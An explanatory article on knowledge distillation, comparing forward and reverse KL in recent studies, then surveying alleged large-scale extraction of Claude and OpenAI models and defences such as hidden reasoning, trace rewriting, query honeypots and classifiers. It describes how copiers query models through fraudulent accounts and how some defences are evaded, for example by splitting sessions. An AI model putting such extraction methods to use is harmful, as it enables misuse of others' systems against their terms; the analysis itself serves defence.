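Two studies from autumn 2026 separate skills from facts. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) uses invented facts that no model could have seen in pretraining and controls which of them the teacher and the student learn. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) measures reasoning and recall separately while a small model trains on a larger one's probabilities. The results depend partly on how training measures the difference between the student's probabilities and the teacher's.

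### Forward and reverse KL

At each step of a text, the teacher gives every possible next token $v$ a probability $p(v)$, and the student gives it a probability $q(v)$. The two KL divergences are

$$D_{\text{forward}}=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}\qquad\qquad D_{\text{reverse}}=\sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. Forward KL weights differences between the models' log-probabilities by the teacher's probabilities, so it is large when the student rarely produces outputs that are likely under the teacher. Reverse KL weights them by the student's probabilities, so it is large when the student often produces outputs that are unlikely under the teacher.

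Suppose the question is the name of the bird in *The Lion King*, and only three answers are possible. The teacher assigns a 90% probability to the right answer, Zazu. The student assigns 0.1% to Zazu and the rest to birds from two other films.

| Next word | Teacher | Student | Change under forward KL | Change under reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zazu | 0.90 | 0.001 | +0.899 | +0.009 |
| Iago | 0.05 | 0.600 | −0.550 | −0.103 |
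| Hedwig | 0.05 | 0.399 | −0.349 | +0.094 |

A model computes a score for each token, then converts the scores into probabilities. The last two columns show how strongly each objective pushes a token's score up or down. He and colleagues derive the formulas $p(v)-q(v)$ for forward KL and $q(v)\left(D_{\text{reverse}}-\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}\right)$ for reverse KL.

Both divergences are well above zero here (5.9 for forward KL and 2.3 for reverse KL), so both objectives penalize the student's error. But forward KL pushes Zazu's score up about 100 times as strongly as reverse KL does. Reverse KL mostly moves probability from Iago to Hedwig, because the teacher assigns both the same low probability and the student assigns more to Iago.

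The reverse push is weak because the formula multiplies it by the student's probability for Zazu. If the student had started with 10% for Zazu, 50% for Iago and 40% for Hedwig, the reverse push on Zazu would have been 0.40, half the forward push of 0.80. Reverse KL therefore works poorly on answers the student almost never produces, and much better on answers it sometimes produces.

A student with enough capacity and perfect training would match the teacher under either objective. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that these conditions rarely hold for language models.

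Reverse KL is popular because a small student often can't match everything the teacher might write. According to *MiniLLM* (2023), forward KL can then lead the student to assign probability to text the teacher would almost never produce, while reverse KL concentrates it on the teacher's main answers. *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that forward KL suits translation, which has few acceptable outputs, while reverse KL suits dialogue, which has many.

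### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation trains the student on text it wrote itself, so the corrections apply to mistakes it makes. The student responds to a prompt, and the teacher computes its probabilities at every position in that response. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, usually by minimizing reverse KL.

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* gives the example of a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan. A 4-billion-weight Qwen student treated the puzzle as arithmetic and overlooked that ice melts. The larger Qwen teacher gave low probabilities to the words that began each error in the student's reasoning. It did not penalize the final answer, which was wrong but followed from the earlier steps. The training therefore corrects the student where its reasoning failed.

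The method also takes less compute than reinforcement learning, which rewards the student for correct final answers. Thinking Machines cite figures from Qwen's developers, whose student reached 74.4% on AIME 2024 after 1,800 GPU hours. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU hours to reach 67.6%.

A side note in the same article suggests why on-policy distillation has trouble teaching new facts. Reverse KL adjusts the probabilities of tokens the student already produces, while fine-tuning on text can make new tokens likely. Thinking Machines therefore trained an assistant for its own company on internal documents before using on-policy distillation.

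### Random tables and the skill of combining them

In Tang and Yang's experiment, a fact is a table that assigns a random digit to every pair of digits. To combine 1234 and 5678 using table 3, the model looks up 1 with 5, 2 with 6, 3 with 7 and 4 with 8, and writes the four results, 9025. No rule connects the entries and the prompt doesn't include the table, so the model has to have memorized it. The student had learned 20 of the 25 tables before the experiment and had never seen the other five.

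The skill is to combine several lookups in the right order. With $\circ_k$ for an operation that uses table $k$, three operations can form a chain or a tree:

$$\text{Chain: }((a\circ_1 b)\circ_2 c)\circ_3 d\qquad\qquad\text{Tree: }(a\circ_1 b)\circ_3(c\circ_2 d)$$

In the chain, each result goes straight into the next operation. In the tree, the model has to work out $a\circ_1 b$ and then $c\circ_2 d$ before it can use the first result. Both need the same tables and the same number of operations. The tests used seven operations on eight numbers, and the models wrote out every step.

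Tang and Yang used four models as students: Qwen3 with 0.6 billion and 4 billion weights, Gemma-2 with 2 billion, and OLMo3 with 7 billion. They first trained each one on the 20 tables and on chains. The 4-billion-weight Qwen3 student then solved every seven-step chain in the test, but only 1.8% of trees with new shapes.

The teachers were copies of the students, given further training. One copy learned the five new tables, another learned trees, and a third learned both. Each scored close to 100% on what it had been taught. A copy with no further training served as a control. Each student then had three rounds of on-policy distillation on 20,000 prompts, with reverse KL as the objective.

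The table gives average results for the four students. "Unseen trees" have shapes that appeared in neither the teacher's training nor distillation, but they use only the 20 familiar tables.

| Teacher's extra training | Test | Correct | Correct at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | Unseen trees | 79.10% | 88.11% |
| New tables | One operation with a new table | 13.12% | 15.74% |
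| New tables | Chains of seven operations with new tables | 0.54% | 2.58% |

The control teacher's students scored 0.72% on unseen trees and 0.03% on single operations with new tables. Students of the teacher that knew both trees and new tables showed the same pattern: they could handle trees but could not reliably recall the new tables.

The skill seems to be new to the student, so fine-tuning may do more than bring out existing abilities. Before distillation, the 4-billion-weight Qwen student solved only 1.45% of trees with 32 attempts at each. But it could already perform each operation and chain them, so it had much of what the new skill required.

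### How much of the tables the students learned

The title's "Not New Knowledge" is too strong for these results. An operation counts as correct only if all four digits are right. The 4-billion-weight Qwen student got 10.95% of single operations right. If its success on each digit was independent, it got about 58% of digits right, far above the 10% expected from guessing. The true figure would be lower if the mistakes clustered in particular tables. In one published failure, the student wrote 0135 instead of 8135, which suggests partial learning.

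The score on chains exaggerates the failure further. Seven operations require 28 correct digits in a row, so a student that got 95% of digits right would complete only about 24% of chains. The 0.54% result therefore adds little evidence that the students failed to learn the tables.

The students seem to have learned the skill almost completely but the facts only partly. That is still a large difference, because the teachers had mastered both.

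### Changing the objective and the source of the text

On-policy distillation differs from the ordinary procedure in two ways, the objective and the author of the training text. Tang and Yang varied them separately for two of the students. These are the percentages of correct single operations with new tables:

| Student | Reverse KL, student's text | Forward KL, student's text | Forward KL, teacher's text |
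|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 10.95 | 54.10 | 54.05 |
| Gemma-2, 2 billion weights | 32.95 | 94.10 | 93.00 |

Switching from reverse to forward KL made a large difference to how well the student learned facts, while changing the source of the text made almost none. The teacher and student in each pair had the same size and design, so a lack of capacity in the student is unlikely to explain the poor result with reverse KL.

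The Qwen student performed its new skill about equally well with forward and reverse KL. When trained on its own text, it scored 76.4% on unseen trees with forward KL and 76.8% with reverse KL. Who wrote the training text mattered more in this experiment. Training on the student's own text led to higher accuracy in three of four comparisons, and the student assigned correct solutions a higher probability in all four. For Qwen with forward KL, using its own text roughly doubled that probability.

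Tang and Yang explain the failure on facts much as in the Zazu example, arguing that a student that gives the right answer almost no probability gets almost no correction for leaving it out. This explanation fits a student that is confident in a wrong answer better than one that is merely unsure. A student that guesses evenly among ten digits already gives the right one a 10% probability, which is enough for reverse KL to provide a useful correction. The partial success on individual digits also suggests that the student received some correction. The explanation is more convincing for names, where there are thousands of possible answers.

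Combining the two objectives gave mixed results. These are the Qwen student's scores with its own text, after training with the tables teacher for facts and the trees teacher for skill:

| Objective | New tables | Unseen trees |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 10.9 | 76.8 |
| Forward KL | 54.1 | 76.4 |
| ToDi, which weights forward and reverse KL separately for each token | 64.3 | 86.4 |
| GKD, which compares both models with their average | 9.1 | 70.6 |
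| EOPD, which adds forward KL where the teacher is unsure | 13.7 | 78.7 |

ToDi beat both pure objectives on both tests, so a method doesn't have to give up facts to gain skill. EOPD's low score on facts makes sense because the teacher predicted the new tables with high confidence, so the method would have added little forward KL. GKD shows that using a measure halfway between the two models isn't enough to do well on both.

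Tang and Yang also looked at where training changed the weights. The changes from learning tables and from learning trees pointed in almost unrelated directions. In the Qwen student, learning tables mostly changed the last quarter of the layers, while learning trees mostly changed the first half. But one of the largest changes from trees was in layer 34, next to the largest change from tables in layer 35, so the separation isn't clean.

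These results come from one training run per condition, so the smaller differences may be noise. Noise is unlikely to explain the gap between forward and reverse KL on facts, because the gap is large and appeared in two different models.

### Recent events and competition mathematics

Random tables are a pure kind of fact, so Tang and Yang also tried real questions. They collected 809 questions about events and changes from 2026, after the student's pretraining ended, and 201 competition problems in mathematics. The student was a 4-billion-weight Qwen model that they had first trained to follow instructions. They made one teacher by training a copy of the student on the answers to the 809 questions, and another by training a copy on worked solutions to competition problems.

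| Model | Questions about 2026 | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 11.25% | 17.41% |
| Knowledge teacher | 84.55% | 13.93% |
| Mathematics teacher | 12.24% | 43.78% |
| Student of the knowledge teacher | 9.64% | 19.40% |
| Student of the mathematics teacher | 10.75% | 23.88% |

In the knowledge experiment, distillation with reverse KL gave the student none of the teacher's advantage, even though the student practised on the test questions. The student in the mathematics experiment improved after practising on 799 problems that were not in the test.

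The student gained only 13 problems out of 201 in mathematics, about a quarter of the gap to the teacher. The student of the knowledge teacher also gained four problems, which suggests how much the score can move for unrelated reasons. In the synthetic experiment, by contrast, the students closed most of the gap in skill.

Tang and Yang used only reverse KL on the real questions. Their result confirms that on-policy distillation can fail to transfer facts outside the laboratory task, but it doesn't show that forward KL would have fixed the problem. Some questions may also have been hard for other reasons, such as having answers made of several tokens that the student rarely combines.

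### Facts learned more slowly in mid-training

He and colleagues found a similar imbalance in mid-training, a setting closer to how developers build models. Mid-training comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. The model keeps predicting the next token, but on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection of text. Their student was an OLMo-2 model with 1 billion weights, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens and then trained on another 60 billion.

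In ordinary mid-training, the only target is the token that actually comes next in the text. Distillation adds the teacher's probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ is forward or reverse KL, and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to the teacher. The student is trained on existing text throughout, so this isn't on-policy distillation.

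The table gives average scores for $\alpha=0.5$ and a teacher with 7 billion weights. The reasoning tests include arithmetic word problems. The recall tests require short factual answers, with no options given, and the last column covers multiple-choice tests such as MMLU.

| Training | Reasoning | Factual recall | Multiple-choice knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training | 10.5 | 27.2 | 27.5 |
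| Ordinary | 26.1 | 30.3 | 41.3 |
| With forward KL | 36.1 | 29.0 | 47.0 |
| With reverse KL | 38.8 | 28.5 | 47.7 |

The distilled students' factual recall rose by 1.8 points with forward KL and 1.4 with reverse KL, compared with 3.1 points in ordinary training. He and colleagues call this the reasoning–recall tradeoff. It appeared with teachers of 1, 7 and 13 billion weights and at every value of $\alpha$ they tried. It also appeared, with more noise, in a 360-million-weight SmolLM2 student.

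Much of the student's gain in multiple-choice knowledge, shown in the last column, may come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. Before mid-training, the student scored 26.9 on MMLU, hardly better than guessing among four options. The multiple-choice scores alone therefore don't show that distillation taught the student more facts.

### Why the teacher helped less with facts

The cause has three parts, starting with the teacher's uncertainty. He and colleagues measured it by entropy:

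$$H=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

Entropy is zero when the teacher puts all its probability on one next token, and it grows as the teacher spreads that probability over more tokens. The teachers' entropy was lower on mathematics and instructions than on web pages or Wikipedia. After "47 × 6 =" only one number is right, while an article about a town could continue in many ways. In every kind of text, the teachers predicted the next token correctly more often when their entropy was lower.

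He et al. sorted facts into five equal groups by how uncertain the 7-billion-weight teacher was about the first token of the answer. By the end of pretraining, the student got that token right for 67% of the facts in the group where the teacher was most certain, and only 5% in the group where it was least certain. The facts left to learn in mid-training were therefore mostly those on which the teacher was least helpful.

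Finally, the teacher's uncertainty weakens the training signal. If $q$ is the student's probability for the correct answer and $p$ is the teacher's, the push on the answer's score is

$$g_{\text{ordinary}}=1-q\qquad\qquad g_{\text{forward}}=(1-\alpha)(1-q)+\alpha(p-q)$$

This leaves out a temperature setting that He and colleagues used to even out the probabilities. Suppose the student gives the correct answer a probability of 2%. Ordinary training pushes that probability up with a strength of 0.98. With $\alpha=0.5$, distillation pushes with a strength of 0.93 if the teacher gives the answer 90%, but only 0.505 if the teacher gives it 5%. If the student gives the answer a higher probability than the teacher does, the teacher's part of the push is negative.

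The measurements agree with this arithmetic. On the facts the teacher was least certain about, forward and reverse KL each gave about half the push of ordinary training. Distilled students also fell furthest behind on those facts.

The same method helped earlier in training. When He and colleagues trained students from random weights on the same mixture of text, moderate forward KL improved both reasoning and recall, because a new student still has all the easy facts to learn and the teacher gives those high probability.

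The evidence for each part is good, though uncertain facts are probably also rarer and harder to learn by any method. Comparison with ordinary training on the same facts addresses much of this concern, because rarity would slow students trained either way.

Forward KL brought back most of the facts in Tang and Yang's experiment but still slowed recall in mid-training. The difference is probably due to the teachers. A teacher that has learned a random table perfectly gives the right digit a probability of almost 100%. Forward KL trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities, even when the teacher is uncertain. The comparisons also differ, because He and colleagues compared distillation with training on text that already contained the right answer.

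### Using the teacher only where it is certain

He and colleagues propose a remedy called Switch Distillation. In each batch of text, it applies reverse KL to the 20% of tokens on which the teacher has the lowest entropy. For the other 80%, the student learns only from the text. The two groups count equally in the loss, so each token in the smaller group has four times the weight of one in the larger.

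With the 7-billion-weight teacher, the student scored 44.7 on reasoning, 29.3 on factual recall and 49.3 on multiple-choice knowledge. Compared with ordinary training, this was 71% better on reasoning and one point worse on recall. With the 13-billion-weight teacher, the student scored 42.1 on reasoning and the same on recall.

The choice of tokens matters, since using a random 20% of tokens lowered reasoning by 6.5 points and recall by 0.8. Giving every token the same weight lowered reasoning by 5.4 points and raised recall by about one point, so part of the benefit for reasoning comes from the extra weight on distilled tokens.

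The cost in recall disappeared after the students had gone through the usual fine-tuning and reinforcement learning:

| Training | Reasoning afterwards | Factual recall afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.5 | 27.5 |
| With forward KL | 45.7 | 27.4 |
| Switch Distillation | 50.6 | 28.2 |

Most of this change came from the ordinary student, which lost 2.8 points of recall during later training. The student with forward KL also caught up, so the tradeoff may matter less in a finished model than it seemed to after mid-training. The remaining differences in recall are small, and none of the improvements on the three recall tests was statistically significant.

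### Copying with text alone

Both studies require the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) explains that the student and teacher must also split text into the same tokens, and that the strongest commercial models usually meet neither requirement. On-policy distillation also requires the teacher to evaluate text that the student wrote, so an interface that lists a few probabilities for the teacher's own words wouldn't be enough.

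Someone who has only the victim's answers normally uses plain training, which is closer to forward KL. If the victim draws its answers at random according to its probabilities $p$, the average loss per token is

$$-\sum_v p(v)\log q(v)=H+D_{\text{forward}}$$

The victim's entropy $H$ doesn't depend on the student, so reducing the loss reduces forward KL. In the *Lion King* example, the victim would answer "Zazu" nine times out of ten, and each time this would push the student's score for Zazu up by 0.999. Each other answer would push it down by 0.001. The average is 0.899, the same as the forward push in the table.

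A copier who collects one answer per prompt gets a noisy version of this average. One time in ten, the student would train on the wrong bird. If the interface always returned the most probable answer, the student would train on Zazu every time. That is better for this fact, but the copier could no longer see that the victim gives some probability to other answers.

The results from Tang and Yang's teacher models suggest that plain training can pass on facts. Each teacher began as a copy of the student and learned the five new tables to 100% accuracy from correct text alone, which shows that the models could store the tables. But the teachers' training used a much higher learning rate than distillation did, so they can't be compared fairly with the distilled students.

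One test by He and colleagues also comes close to copying a model from its text alone. On the 20% of tokens where the teacher was most certain, they replaced its full probabilities with its single most likely token. Compared with Switch Distillation, factual recall rose by 1.3 points to 30.6, slightly above ordinary training, while reasoning fell by 6.4 points to 38.3. Full probabilities seem to have helped reasoning more than facts. But the student still learned from ordinary text on the other 80% of tokens, and someone copying a model through its answers wouldn't have that text in the same form.

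The two studies show that the training objective can create a gap between skills and facts, but they don't explain every gap in earlier extraction experiments. Gudibande and colleagues used plain training to copy ChatGPT, so reverse KL can't have caused their students' poor recall. A better explanation is that the collected answers left out some facts and repeated others too few times. ChatGPT's uncertainty could also have contributed, because an unsure model gives more wrong answers for students to learn from.

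Some newer text-only copying methods move away from forward KL. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the general approach, in which the student writes responses and gets feedback based only on the teacher's text. GAD, one of the methods Liu and colleagues compare, works this way.

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye and colleagues, 2025) illustrates GAD with a toy example in which the teacher's probabilities over ten outputs had several peaks and the student could form only one. Plain training spread the student's probability over all the outputs, while GAD concentrated it on those the student could reach. This resembles reverse KL, so GAD may share reverse KL's weakness with facts the student almost never produces. GAD's student had the lowest MMLU score in Liu and colleagues' comparison, but its writing had also become badly repetitive,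 which suggests a wider problem with the training.

*SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) may avoid that weakness. It pairs each of the victim's responses with one the student wrote before any training. Every pair includes the victim's text, so the student trains directly on any new fact in it, even if the student would never have produced that fact itself. Like Ye and colleagues, Chen, Wang and colleagues relied mainly on GPT-4o's ratings of chat responses, which a student can raise without learning any new facts.

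## What the differences mean for defenders

The owner of a language model has the most to lose where a student model can learn a lot from few answers. In the experiments so far, students learned output formats, narrow skills and written procedures more easily this way than rare facts. RAND rates model extraction as low to moderate in difficulty but high in consequence, because the owner can lose revenue, competitive advantage and future investment. Attackers can also search a copy for weaknesses in private before they target the original.

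Since February 2026, American developers have accused competitors of copying their models on a very large scale. The developers' reports are the best guide to which abilities copiers want, though the developers have an interest in how the public sees the copying.

### The campaigns that developers reported

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), named seven companies, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026): Alibaba, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. All the figures in the table are Anthropic's own.

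| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | What the company allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | 151 million, May to July | Reasoning |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | | Coding, tool use |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe answers |
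| Zhipu | | 3.4 million, June to July | Reasoning, cybersecurity |

None of these companies is said to have targeted factual recall. That fits the earlier experiments, since a student model can apply the steps in a reasoning trace to new problems, while a copier has to ask about each fact separately. But the companies may have chosen their targets for commercial reasons, since coding assistants sell well. The list also shows only what the copiers were looking for, not how much their student models learned.

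Attackers can use a victim model to grade answers as well as to supply answers to imitate. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude mark answers against a set of criteria, which gives a student model scores to learn from through reinforcement learning. A defence that makes the victim's reasoning harder to imitate wouldn't prevent this.

The volumes are far larger than is typical in published research. DeepSeek trained its small R1 models on 800,000 examples, and Alibaba's alleged total is almost 190 times that. But many of the exchanges may never have become training examples. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot sent Claude about 300,000 requests from its own customers in ten days and showed those customers the answers, and that Alibaba used Claude to help build its training infrastructure.

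Anthropic's earlier count for Alibaba is compatible with its later count of 151 million exchanges. Lawfare describes a letter in which Anthropic told US lawmakers of 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, at least 122 million more came in the next eight weeks. That averages about 2.2 million a day, which is below the peak of almost 3 million a day that Anthropic reported.

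OpenAI also told a US House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. On September 30, OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that OpenAI found related activity among more than 15,000 users and linked a core group to Moonshot. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Google has joined both companies in arguing that distillation lets rivals reproduce advanced abilities faster and more cheaply.

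### What the reports establish

Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Zhipu didn't immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's claims in October. US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting abilities from American models in a September 8 advisory. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation has contributed to China's AI sector.

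In its February post, Anthropic claims that the accused companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. This goes further than the evidence it describes, such as account data that matched the profiles of Moonshot's staff, which is about who sent the requests. To find out how much the answers helped, someone would have to train the same model with and without them. Anthropic also uses the claim to defend export controls on chips, which it already supported.

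Anthropic says Zhipu took cybersecurity abilities from American models while developing GLM-5.3. CAISSI, a US centre for AI standards, then assessed GLM-5.3 as the most capable model for cyber operations among those with public weights. The allegation and the finding are easy to confuse, but the assessment covers only what the model can do and does not establish where it learned to do it.

The newest allegation has the least public evidence behind it. In October, the news site The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. IBTimes UK calls the claim unverified because nobody has independently published the server logs, account records or training data that could confirm it.

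Outsiders can't yet settle such questions by testing the finished model. Liu and colleagues tried DuFFin, a method that counts how often a suspect model picks the same answers as the victim on multiple-choice exam questions. Three student models that had trained on the victim's answers agreed with it on 25% to 47% of 508 questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which hadn't, agreed on 71%, perhaps because it belongs to the same model family as the victim. Overall, the method ranked models that weren't copies above copies more often than the reverse.

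The dispute is also about permission. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate method and that developers routinely use it on their own models. Fortune (2026) questioned where industry standard practice begins. IBTimes UK describes the allegations as mainly about breaches of service agreements, but no court has established that these breaches occurred.

### Hiding, shortening and rewriting the reasoning

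A developer can hide a model's reasoning traces, so that a copier can train a student model only on the final answers, perhaps with brief explanations. This works best when the answer is short, like a number. When a customer asks for a proof or a program, the developer has to include the steps, and a copier can get them by making the same request.

Shortening a reasoning trace keeps the main steps and leaves out false starts and repeated checks. Shortening may protect the model very little, since small student models didn't reliably learn more from long traces than from short ones. A student would learn less from a summary that left out a necessary step, but that summary would also be less useful to the customer.

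The third approach changes the text so that a person can still use it but a student learns less from it. Liu and colleagues tested three versions:

- ADS changes how the victim chooses its words, using a substitute student to estimate which choices would make poor training material.
- DOGe trains the part of a model that turns its calculations into words, so that the responses are harder to learn from.
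- Trace Rewriting has a language model rewrite each finished response before the customer receives it.

The table gives the average accuracy of their Qwen student on the same six tests as before, after 1,000 queries.

| Extraction method | Unaltered responses | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 57.3 |
| QEDKS | 63.3 | 59.8 | 63.8 | 62.6 |
| SODA | 57.7 | 58.3 | 57.5 | 57.1 |

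A defence's effect depended on how the copier used the responses. ADS lowered the QEDKS student's score by 3.5 points, while the SODA student scored slightly higher with it. Trace Rewriting was the only defence that lowered all three students' scores, by 0.3 to 0.8 points, and it also made their responses less similar to the victim's.

That consistency is weak evidence. The limited number of test questions alone gives each average a standard error of roughly half a point, and each score comes from a single training run. Even if Trace Rewriting had no effect, there would be about a one in eight chance of all three scores falling.

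The experiment is also a weak test of protecting reasoning. Most of the prompts were ordinary chatbot requests, and the victim wasn't a specialised reasoning model, so there were probably few long reasoning traces to spoil. Without the untrained student's scores, it is unclear how much a perfect defence could have lowered the trained student's scores.

### The knowledge honeypot

A honeypot is a decoy that attracts attackers and wastes their time. In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) built one out of knowledge, for services in a specialised field. They call knowledge "task-critical" if training a model on questions and answers about it significantly improves the model on a given set of tasks, and "low-transferability" if the same training brings little or no improvement. The label depends on the tasks, so grammar is low-transferability for medical exams but task-critical for correcting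 essays.

To build the honeypot, Dai and Dong had a language model propose obsolete or marginal topics, such as the theory that four bodily fluids govern health. They trained a small model on each topic and kept the topics that raised its test score by at most two points. This left 1,500 topics per field. The prepared answer about each topic mentions three others.

The service then gives every query a suspicion score:

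$$s_t=0.20+0.15\,L_t+0.15\,K_t+\min\left(0.35,\;0.7\,\frac{t+1}{B}\right)$$

Here $L_t$ is 1 if the query has at least eight tokens, and $K_t$ is 1 if it contains a word such as "define" or "explain". The last term grows with the number of queries $t$ in the session, and $B$ is the copier's query budget. When the score passes 0.6, the service answers normally but adds a sentence that mentions a honeypot topic. A copier who follows up on new terms will ask about that topic, then about the three topics mentioned in the answer, and so on.

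Dai and Dong tested this mainly against a method based on Li, Yuan and colleagues' attack, which picks its questions in that way. Dong also co-authored the attack. The student model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was trained to copy the victim, GPT-4.1, with a budget of 500 queries. Across five medical, financial and legal tests, the honeypot lowered the student's agreement with the victim from 44.0% to 37.8% on average. On MedQA's medical exam questions, the student's accuracy fell from 58.3% to 50.1%.

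That may be most of what the student had gained. The same Llama model scored 49.0% on MedQA before training in Li, Yuan and colleagues' experiment, although the two set-ups may differ. Wasted queries probably don't explain the whole effect, because about 150 answers produced most of the gain in that experiment. The obsolete material may also have done harm, since the filter removed topics that helped the small model but kept any that made it worse.

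The honeypot did much less against copiers who don't follow up the victim's terms:

| How the copier chooses questions | Queries about honeypot topics | Fall in agreement on MedQA, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Follows up terms in the victim's answers | 75.5% | 7.8 |
| Picks from a fixed pool the questions on which the student is least certain | 29.8% | 4.4 |
| Uses a fixed list | 20.0% | 2.7 |
| Writes questions where the student's training is going worst | 15.5% | 2.6 |
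| Writes questions like those in the test | 7.7% | 0.9 |

The last figure is smaller than the variation between runs. The effect also shrank to 1.1 points when the 500 queries were split across 20 sessions, because the suspicion score resets each session.

Some of the published numbers don't fit the formula. With a budget of 500, no query before about the 72nd can score above 0.6, yet Dai and Dong report that detection began at the fifth. They also report an average score of 0.86 for copiers, but the highest possible score is 0.85. In another test, when they raised the threshold to 0.8, the student agreed with the victim more often than it did with no defence (65.8% against 62.3%). Until someone explains these discrepancies, the size of the effect is uncertain.

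Even if the results hold, the method suits a different kind of copying from the campaigns Anthropic describes. Those involved millions of exchanges about reasoning and code, which a set of 1,500 obscure topics could hardly absorb. A general-purpose model also has customers in every field, so far less knowledge is irrelevant to all their tasks.

### What ordinary users pay

Dai and Dong report no harm to ordinary users, but their main check couldn't have found much. They ran 8,242 ordinary questions through the detector, which flagged none. If they scored each question as the first in its session, its score could reach only about 0.50, below the threshold for a flag. Their worst-case calculation stops at 50 questions, but a medical student who asked 72 long questions beginning with "explain" in one session would cross the threshold.

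A flagged user still gets the normal answer, so the harm would usually be small. But the extra sentence may state that a medical mechanism resembles an obsolete theory, which the service chooses by its links in the honeypot without checking that the two are related. In a medical service, that could mislead someone.

Detecting copiers by their queries carries a similar risk. In Liu and colleagues' tests, two of three detectors caught every batch of queries from QEDKS, which writes its own questions, but almost none from SeqKD, which sends ordinary ones. The tests included only four batches of harmless queries for measuring false alarms, so a detector that wrongly flags one harmless batch in ten could easily have flagged none of them.

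The only published large-scale figures come from Anthropic, which estimates in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new methods have cut the data copiers collect by around 90% to 99%. One of these methods is a classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, and Anthropic says its false-positive rate is below 0.1%. At 0.1%, a service with ten million legitimate requests a day would wrongly block 10,000 of them.

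Anthropic's defences have also forced some developers to update software that uses Claude, and since September 24 the company has charged customers for some blocked requests, as CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that customers whom the filter flags by mistake may find such a charge hard to accept. Hiding the model's reasoning also gives honest users less to check when an answer looks wrong. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

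It is hard to say how much protection these measures provide. The estimate is Anthropic's own, and KultureGeek notes that it isn't an independent audit. It also measures data, but Anthropic cares about how good the copies become. One percent of Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges would be 1.5 million, still more than DeepSeek used to train its small R1 models. The comparison is rough, because many exchanges may have contained no reasoning. But s1 improved greatly after training on 1,000 traces, so cutting the data by 99% could reduce a student model's gain by much less than 99%.

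Copiers can also move to another provider. IBTimes UK reported, citing sources, that Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the Chinese companies towards OpenAI. Anthropic expects that it and the copiers will keep adapting to each other indefinitely, and says it hasn't yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round its defences.

### Which advantages last

Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that broad imitation of a stronger model didn't make up for the weaker base models they started from. This suggests that a lead in pretraining protects a developer better than private fine-tuning data does. A company that fine-tunes a public model on private examples is more exposed, because a copier can start from the same public model and needs only enough answers to show what the fine-tuning changed.

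The later success of reasoning distillation weakens the first half of that argument. R1 gained much of its skill at mathematics from expensive reinforcement learning after pretraining, yet a student model trained on its written solutions acquired a large part of that skill. But the student was already strong before this training, so a lead in pretraining protects a developer mainly from rivals without a good base model. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot all train their own base models, so they are in a much better position to use Claude's reasoning than the developers of open models were in 2023.

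Private data can contain both skills and facts, so the second half also needs a qualification. Suppose a law firm fine-tunes a public model on 10,000 old case files. A copier might pick up the style of the firm's letters from a few dozen answers, but would have to ask about each case to learn how it was settled. The firm could protect those facts even better by keeping them in a database that only its staff can search, instead of in the model's weights.

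Computing power is hard to copy. Anthropic argues that extraction at scale requires advanced chips, so a rival with few of them can't make full use of the answers it collects. A rival with enough chips may quickly catch up on any ability that shows in the answers. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.
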